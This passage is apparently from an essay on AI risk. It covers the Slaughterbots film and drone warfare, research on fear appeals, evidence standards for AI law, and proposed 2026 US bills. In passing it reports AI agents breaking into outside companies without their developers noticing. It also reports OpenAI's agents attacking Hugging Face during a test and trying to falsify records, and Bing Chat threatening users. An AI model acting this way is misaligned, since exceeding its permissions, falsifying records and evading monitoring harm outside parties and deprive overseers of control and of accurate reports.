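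Russell and his coauthors correctly predicted that drone production would rise dramatically, but they expected this to happen once autonomy allowed one operator to launch thousands of drones. Instead, Ukraine and Russia trained large numbers of pilots. Choussat (2026) reported in July that people still flew most small drones directly, by radio or through a fibre-optic cable, and that software took over only for the last part of the attack, usually after a person had chosen the target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that such software could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

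Choussat explains that full autonomy is hard because an army's drone has to avoid its own side's troops, see through camouflage and decoys, and get past defences. These difficulties are less reassuring about terrorism, because an attacker willing to kill anyone in a crowd doesn't need to tell friend from foe, and Russell told Crowder that 50% reliability would be enough. But there is no public evidence of anyone using, on any scale, drones that pick out individuals by face, as the film's drones do.

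With these prices and hit rates, we can check the salesman's offer of half a city for $25 million.

| Price of one drone | Drones for $25 million | Deaths if 15% hit | Deaths if 75% hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 (Weaver's estimate) | 125,000 | 19,000 | 94,000 |
| $500 (typical in Ukraine) | 50,000 | 7,500 | 37,500 |

The table assumes that every hit kills one person, that nobody defends the city and that the attacker can launch all the drones. Even so, the attack could not kill half the people in a large city, though the smallest figure is more than twice the death toll of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Launching the drones would be the hardest part. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and attacked several air bases. By Ukraine's account, the operation took a year and a half to prepare and used one pilot for each drone. An operation to launch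 50,000 would be more than 400 times as large, and it would still need trucks even if the drones were autonomous and needed no pilots.

The claim that no defence works was false. Jamming defeats many radio-controlled drones, and both armies hang nets over roads near the front, which is close to what Scharre meant by chicken wire. But he also called the idea that people are helpless against such drones a "farce", and the war does not support his dismissal. A senior Ukrainian lawmaker estimated in early 2025 that drones were causing about 70% of casualties on both sides. Weaver had warned that nobody could jam a drone that didn't need a radio link. Drones controlled through fibre-optic cables have proved him right, although they are flown by people rather than autonomous. Weaver also expected civilian areas to be harder to protect than military ones, because police can't fire lasers or bullets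 over a city or spend a million dollars on each defensive system.

In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in Ukraine's Kherson region, killing almost 150 people, and that the attacks amounted to a crime against humanity. The film's most disturbing image, a small drone chasing a defenceless person, has therefore been documented in real life, although people flew those drones on behalf of a known army.

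No terrorist group or unknown attacker has used a large swarm to kill people. Breaking Defense mentions ISIS's use of small drones as flying bombs and an attempt to kill Venezuela's president with two drones, and *Moving Targets* warns that extremists may copy methods from Ukraine. Scharre and Russell both expected small attacks like these. The film is set in an undated near future, so the absence of a large attack does not refute it. Three years after its release, a critic in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* knew of nobody publicly developing such drones and took this as a sign that they were not so easy to build or so useful. That is reasonable evidence about open programmes, but a government could keep such a project secret.

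Russell's two-year estimate can't be judged either, because it applied only to a crash programme and nobody is known to have run one. Breaking Defense reported that he later said Switzerland's defence department had made some of these devices and that they worked. In the narrower test that Swiss officials published in 2018, researchers fired a 3-gram explosive charge at a model head and concluded that a victim would have very little chance of surviving. This confirms that a tiny drone could carry enough explosive to kill, but it provides no evidence that the drone could find its victim.

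### What frightening messages do

Psychologists have tested frightening messages for decades, mostly on health and safety. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The studies measured the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a frightening message and of a comparison group. On average, the frightening message had a modest effect, moving people 0.29 standard deviations towards what it recommended. This means that a randomly chosen person who had received the message would be closer to the recommendation than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58% of the time.

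Frightening messages were more effective when they advised people what to do, especially when they also assured people that they could follow the advice or that it would help. Messages without such assurances had weaker effects but did not backfire. Frightening messages also worked better when they recommended something people had to do only once, such as getting vaccinated. The *Slaughterbots* campaign fits these findings well. Russell ends the film by telling viewers that they can still prevent this future, and the Future of Life Institute (2021) asked people to sign a petition when it released a sequel.

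An assurance that a petition will help can make the film more persuasive, whether or not the advice is good. Scharre argued that a ban would not stop terrorists from making crude weapons. The Conversation's *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins* includes the reply that even an imperfect ban would limit the number of weapons governments stockpile, and so the number that terrorists could obtain.

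People can also come to fear a danger that does not exist. A 1974 study by Smart and Fejer, one of those Tannenbaum and colleagues included, tested frightening messages about marijuana and about a drug the researchers had invented. The messages about marijuana had almost no effect on people's intentions. The message about the invented drug had an effect of 1.66 standard deviations, among the largest in the collection. This is likely because people already had opinions about marijuana but knew only what the researchers told them about the invented drug. Most people who watched *Slaughterbots* in 2017 probably knew similarly little about autonomous weapons.

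Only 71 of the 248 studies measured whether people felt afraid, so something else in the messages may have helped persuade them. Most of the studies also concerned dangers that people can reduce by changing their own habits, such as by giving up smoking, but people cannot avoid a drone swarm this way.

### Vivid stories and judgements of likelihood

Other experiments measured how imagining an event changes people's estimates of its probability. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an illness supposedly spreading on their campus. Some students read that it caused familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others read that it caused symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who had to imagine having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the illness than students who had only read about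 them. Imagining the hard-to-picture symptoms made the illness seem less likely.

This result supports both the film's defenders and its critics. It suggests that people underrate dangers they find hard to picture, which a good film could correct. But how easily people can picture an illness is unrelated to how likely they are to catch it, so a film about an improbable danger would also raise their estimates.

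Detail can make a scenario seem more likely than it is, even to professionals. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups at a forecasting conference about the coming year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, although an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break alone. Similarly, the mass production, theft, coordination and failed defences in *Slaughterbots* each make the film more convincing but make it less likely that events would happen exactly as shown.

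Strong feelings can also make people less sensitive to probability. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students in 2001 how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For a $20 fine, the answers were $1 and $18. The study was small and the questions were hypothetical. But if the same pattern holds for extinction risks, a frightened audience might react in much the same way to all of the experts' estimates, which range from a fraction of a percent to more than ten percent.

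Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments available in 1982 and found little evidence that vivid information generally sways people more than dull information. Vividness seems to matter more in some situations than in others, so we can't assume that *Slaughterbots* changed its viewers' estimates by any particular amount, and no experiment appears to have measured the film's effect on them.

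Critics also often complain that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read headlines about its benefits or about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants in every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

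This is good evidence against the complaint as it applies to ordinary people's worries. It is weaker evidence about institutions such as parliamentary committees, which have limited time for hearings and can't attend to two concerns at once as easily as a person can. The participants also answered questions soon after reading headlines, and years of exposure to such stories may have a different effect.

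### Whether the fear was worth it

Russell gave Crowder a reasonable justification for the film. A senior US defence official had told Russell that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films. The official had consulted experts about that risk, but it was not the one Russell was warning of. After years of open letters in academic language, a film was a quick way to explain that one person might be able to launch thousands of weapons. This is a mechanism argument, which people can examine without being frightened.

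The film also led some people to look for evidence. Weaver worked out what a drone would cost, Scharre set out the film's assumptions, and the Swiss researchers cited the film as a reason for their test. If a frightening story prompts such work, the public ends up better informed, even when some of the story's details prove wrong. But many more people saw the film than read any of the replies, and most who saw only the film couldn't tell that its claims about cost were sound and its claim about defences was false.

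The drones in the Future of Life Institute's film are computer-generated, so the institute could have made the same film even if such drones were physically impossible. However alarming the film is, it is therefore not evidence that an attack is more likely. The Swiss test is such evidence, because the charge penetrated the model head when it could have failed to.

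## How much evidence lawmakers should require

Lawmakers must decide whether to act on a warning before anyone knows whether it is right. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

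### From a veto to a law in California

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He rejected any solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, which seems to mean measurements of how its abilities are changing. He wanted evidence of trends rather than proof of harm, since he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe.

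Newsom held his own argument to a lower standard, giving no evidence that small models would become as dangerous as large ones. Later events partly support him. The AI worm that researchers released on a test network in June 2026 used a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. But the agents that broke into outside companies that year ran on some of the most capable models.

The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied in a statement published by the California State Senate that it was "patently absurd" to suggest the bill lacked empirical evidence. He cited the leading AI researchers who had helped write it. Their involvement is a reason to take the bill seriously, but it reflects expert opinion, not the measurements Newsom had asked for.

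Newsom turned to the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers for the analysis he wanted, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025. It accepted a much wider range of evidence than observed harm, including comparisons with earlier industries, simulations, and tests in which people try to make a system misbehave. The researchers wrote that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode. The example shows that an argument about how a technology would cause harm can be enough when the science behind it is settled. No comparable theory exists for loss of control of AI, so lawmakers have to decide how much weight to give a less certain prediction.

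Bommasani and Singer's group found clear evidence of harm from AI-assisted scams, fake intimate images, biased systems and privacy violations. For AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, the evidence was unclear but growing, even between their March draft and the final version. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one test, and Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning level for help with serious cyberattacks. Much of this evidence came from the companies, which can gain from looking either safe or powerful, so it is hard to tell whether any bias overstates or understates the risks.

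The California report recommended ways to get more evidence, such as disclosure rules, whistleblower protection, outside evaluations and an incident reporting system, but it endorsed no bill. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that after SB 1047 failed, bills in several states were already putting more weight on transparency and less on liability. Newsom signed California's version, SB 53, in September 2025. Tam explains in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that the law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same kind of threshold that Newsom had criticised a year earlier.

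SB 53 doesn't let the state block a model, so the state never has to prove that one is dangerous. Instead, companies have to produce the evidence, but the law is weak on which events they must report. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws generally count an event as a critical incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death or injury, though they also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. It might qualify as deception because OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records, but a law meant to produce evidence should not leave this in doubt. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses so they can learn from them before anyone dies.

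Newsom has since gone much further. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from late 2026 that would let the state shut down a model in an emergency, put major AI companies under independent evaluators, and cap the computing power they use for AI research done by AI. None of this is law yet, and the legislature returns on 7 December. The change is consistent with Newsom's veto, because the summer's break-ins provided evidence that did not exist in 2024. He may also be following voters, since about three quarters of Californians wanted mandatory safety testing even before the break-ins.

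### Whether asking for evidence delays action

In July 2025, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the California report, published "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy" in Science. They argued that governments should use the best available evidence and write laws that produce more of it. They wanted companies to test models before release and disclose more about their safety practices, and governments to monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats.

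Many of the same people took a stricter position in an earlier article (2024), arguing that the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before lawmakers adopt "highly committal policy". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticized that article in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that the available evidence is a biased sample, so lawmakers who rely on it alone will systematically neglect some risks.

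The evidence is biased partly because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on why. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot a model that insults an ethnic group, but they have more trouble detecting subtler prejudice in its choice of words.

Rare disasters are a further problem, because a system can look safe for years before one happens. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. By then the whole fleet had flown 24 successful missions. Two of the programme's 135 missions ended in disaster, and at that rate the chance of 24 successes in a row is about 70%, so the good record was weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

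Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence about AI with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. They invite readers to guess which of three quotations concerns AI. One comes from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Another comes from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The third comes from Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress who opposed SB 1047.

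The situations were different, though the quotations sound alike. A year before the doctor testified, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the evidence he demanded already existed. Lofgren's group wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, which was true in 2024. The comparison is more useful as a warning about who holds the evidence. Tobacco companies knew more about their product than they admitted, and AI companies know more about their unreleased models than anyone else does. Bommasani and Singer's group drew the same lesson from tobacco and oil but declined to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

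Casper and colleagues found that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including Li, had not disclosed their ties to companies that regulation might affect. They are right that readers should have known about these ties. But the article also called for incident reporting and monitoring, so it seems unlikely that it was meant to protect the industry, even though it didn't specify what regulators should do about either.

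The two sides partly agree. Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory goals that would help people find and study AI risks, and these overlap considerably with the recommendations in Science. Ignorance is a very good reason to make companies disclose what they know, but a weaker reason to ban a product, since a ban can be costly and hard to reverse. The two sides still disagree about whether ignorance can justify a ban.

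### The evidence dilemma and a rule for acting

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. Waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, and a sudden jump in what AI can do might make it too late to prevent harm.

The simplest rule for deciding when to act compares the expected benefit of a precaution with its cost. A government should act when

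p × L × r > C

where p is the probability of the disaster, L the loss it would cause, r the share of that loss the precaution would avert, and C the cost of the precaution. The break-even probability is C / (L × r). If a precaution costs $1 billion and would avert 10% of a $10 trillion loss, it is worth taking whenever p is above 0.1%.

| Cost of the precaution | Loss | Share averted | Break-even probability |
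|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 trillion | 10% | 0.1% |
| $1 billion | $10 trillion | 1% | 1% |
| $100 billion | $10 trillion | 10% | 10% |
| $10 million | $1 billion | 10% | 10% |

People argue far more about p than about r, although an error in either has the same effect. If companies can easily evade a safety law, its r may be close to zero, and then even a high probability of disaster does not justify the law.

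Under the same rule, whether lawmakers should wait for more evidence depends on how quickly it would arrive compared with the risk. Suppose they think p is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, with the other figures as in the table's top row. If they act at once, they gain $9 billion on average if p is 1% and lose $0.9 billion if it is 0.01%, so the expected gain is $4.05 billion. If they could first find out which figure was right and act only if it was 1%, the expected gain would be $4.5 billion. The information is therefore worth up to $450 million, which would pay for a great deal of testing. But if more than 9% of the danger falls within the time it takes to find out, they do better to act immediately.

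### Where the rule breaks down

The rule needs a probability, and nobody has a reliable one for unprecedented disasters. Averaging a range of guesses is of limited help because the highest guess can dominate the result. In the example above, the average of 1% and 0.01% is about 0.5%, five times the break-even level. An alarming estimate can therefore nearly settle the question if lawmakers give it half the weight, regardless of where it came from.

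Weighing precautions against expected losses is harder when the possible loss is very large. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that value, the extinction of eight billion people would be a loss of about $100 quadrillion, and a $1 billion precaution that averted a tenth of it would be worth taking at a probability of one in ten million. No forecaster can distinguish such a probability from zero. Counting future generations lowers the threshold further, and if the loss is unlimited, any precaution would be worth taking, including two that contradict each other. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that some reasonable-looking assumptions about climate change lead to an infinite expected loss. An analyst can avoid this by capping L, but the choice of cap then largely determines the answer.

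A precaution can also create risks of its own. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany closed nuclear power stations and burned more coal. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. To allow for this, the rule becomes

p × L × r > C + q × M

where q is the probability that the precaution causes a new disaster and M is the loss from it. If the $1 billion precaution had even a 0.01% chance of causing another $10 trillion disaster, its real cost would double and the break-even probability would rise to 0.2%. Newsom's worry about a false sense of security was a risk of this kind, though he didn't estimate its size.

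### How often precaution has been a false alarm

The precautionary principle, in its mild form, holds that governments need not wait for scientific certainty before guarding against serious harm. Its critics say it leads to expensive false alarms. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tested this criticism in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). They collected 88 cases that people had described as false alarms and judged that only four really were: the 1976 American campaign against swine flu, restrictions on food irradiation, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, and the response to a blight of American maize. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists had not yet settled the question, or regulators had never acted on the alarm.

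This is a useful answer to critics who treat their list of false alarms as established fact. The figure of 4 in 88, or about 5%, measures how often the critics were right by Hansen and Tickner's criteria. It is not the share of all precautions that are mistaken, because Hansen and Tickner began with cases that critics had complained about. Their criteria also favoured precaution. An unsettled case did not count as a false alarm, nor did a mistaken warning that regulators had ignored, although ignored warnings matter a great deal in judging how reliable warnings are. The agency's longer case studies have a similar bias, because most of them concern hazards that turned out to be real.

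A more basic reason false alarms are hard to count is that banning a harmless product may stop the research that would have shown it was harmless. If governments allow a dangerous product, the harm to its victims eventually provides the evidence. The rules that followed Asilomar are an exception because they let the research continue, and regulators could relax them as results came in.

Even an accurate count would not settle how cautious to be, because that depends on how much harm each false alarm does. At a break-even probability of 0.1%, a government could take a thousand such precautions, find 999 of them unnecessary, and still break even. The swine flu campaign did far more harm than saccharin labels. It vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and the vaccine gave about one in 100,000 of them, or more than 400 people, a serious nerve disorder.

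### Sunstein's criticism and a reply

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He thought hardly anyone would dispute the principle's mild form, but he objected to a stronger version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative. Since regulation usually carries possible risks too, this version forbids both regulating and not regulating. For example, a regulator who delays a new drug protects people from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, often the ones that are hard to picture.

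The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that the paralysis disappears once a precautionary rule states how bad a harm must be, and how much evidence is needed, to trigger a response. The same standard then applies to any harm the response might cause. If a plausible mechanism for a catastrophe is enough to justify a restriction, the restriction fails only if there is an equally plausible mechanism by which it would cause a catastrophe itself.

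Steel's version gives a fairly clear answer about mirror bacteria. Making them might cause an irreversible disaster, while not making them would mainly mean giving up some medical progress that chemists can pursue in other ways. Steel's version is less decisive about AI, because opponents of a halt can describe a catastrophe that the halt itself might cause. When Amodei proposed legislation in November 2026, he rejected a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. That argument is weaker against narrower measures, such as delaying one model for a few months after it fails a test.

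### What the bills of 2026 would require

Demonstrations and incidents seem to have changed minds in Washington more than probability estimates did. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Trump administration officials had dismissed concerns about AI for months before Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that the summer's incidents had made substantial catastrophic risks clear. This overstates the evidence, because none of the incidents came close to a catastrophe. They did show that agents could break into outside companies without their developers noticing, which is a good reason for binding rules.

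The government already has some informal influence over AI releases. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government asked it to. The administration approved a broad launch in July. Several bills would put such decisions into law, and they differ greatly in how much evidence the government would need.

| Bill | What allows the government to block a model | Who carries the burden |
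|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A reported incident outside testing | The Department of Homeland Security has to order a slowdown or shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | A written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | The Commerce Secretary has to justify the order if the developer challenges it |
| MONITOR Act | Nothing further, because no model may be released without approval | The developer has to obtain approval |

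The AI Kill Switch Act requires the most evidence, because something has to go wrong before it applies. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems offered to outside customers and incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents were taking a test and used an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it.

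The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary act before any harm occurs. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escape from control. The bill defines an "imminent" risk as one that is present or impending. It gives no minimum probability, so officials and judges would have to decide whether a 1% chance is material.

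According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. This protects developers from a ban that continues after the reasons for it no longer apply. The requirement could make renewal difficult if the danger came from an ability the model still had, because after 90 days the government might have nothing new to report.

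Another part of the FRONTIER Act resembles the break-even rule. Independent organisations would check whether the largest developers had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The comparison is sensible, but it relies on the same unreliable probability estimates as the break-even rule.

Under the MONITOR Act, uncertainty would count against the developer. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe the Act as a full licensing system, but they consider a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, stronger still. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use, and models would have to meet government standards. It is the only one of these bills whose routine tests would clearly have come before the attack on Hugging Face, because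 the attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill also includes an emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The burden of proof also depends on what happens when the government doesn't finish a review on time. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes another proposal, the American AI Security Act, under which the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed its deadline, for example because it was understaffed, the developer could release the model just as it could after a favourable review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticised an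 earlier federal plan because its requirements would bind companies only to the extent that the reviewing agency had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

Delay may be the biggest weakness of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues note that the emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. The length of task that AI agents can complete has recently doubled about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, task length would grow 32-fold before the government's evaluators began their routine tests.
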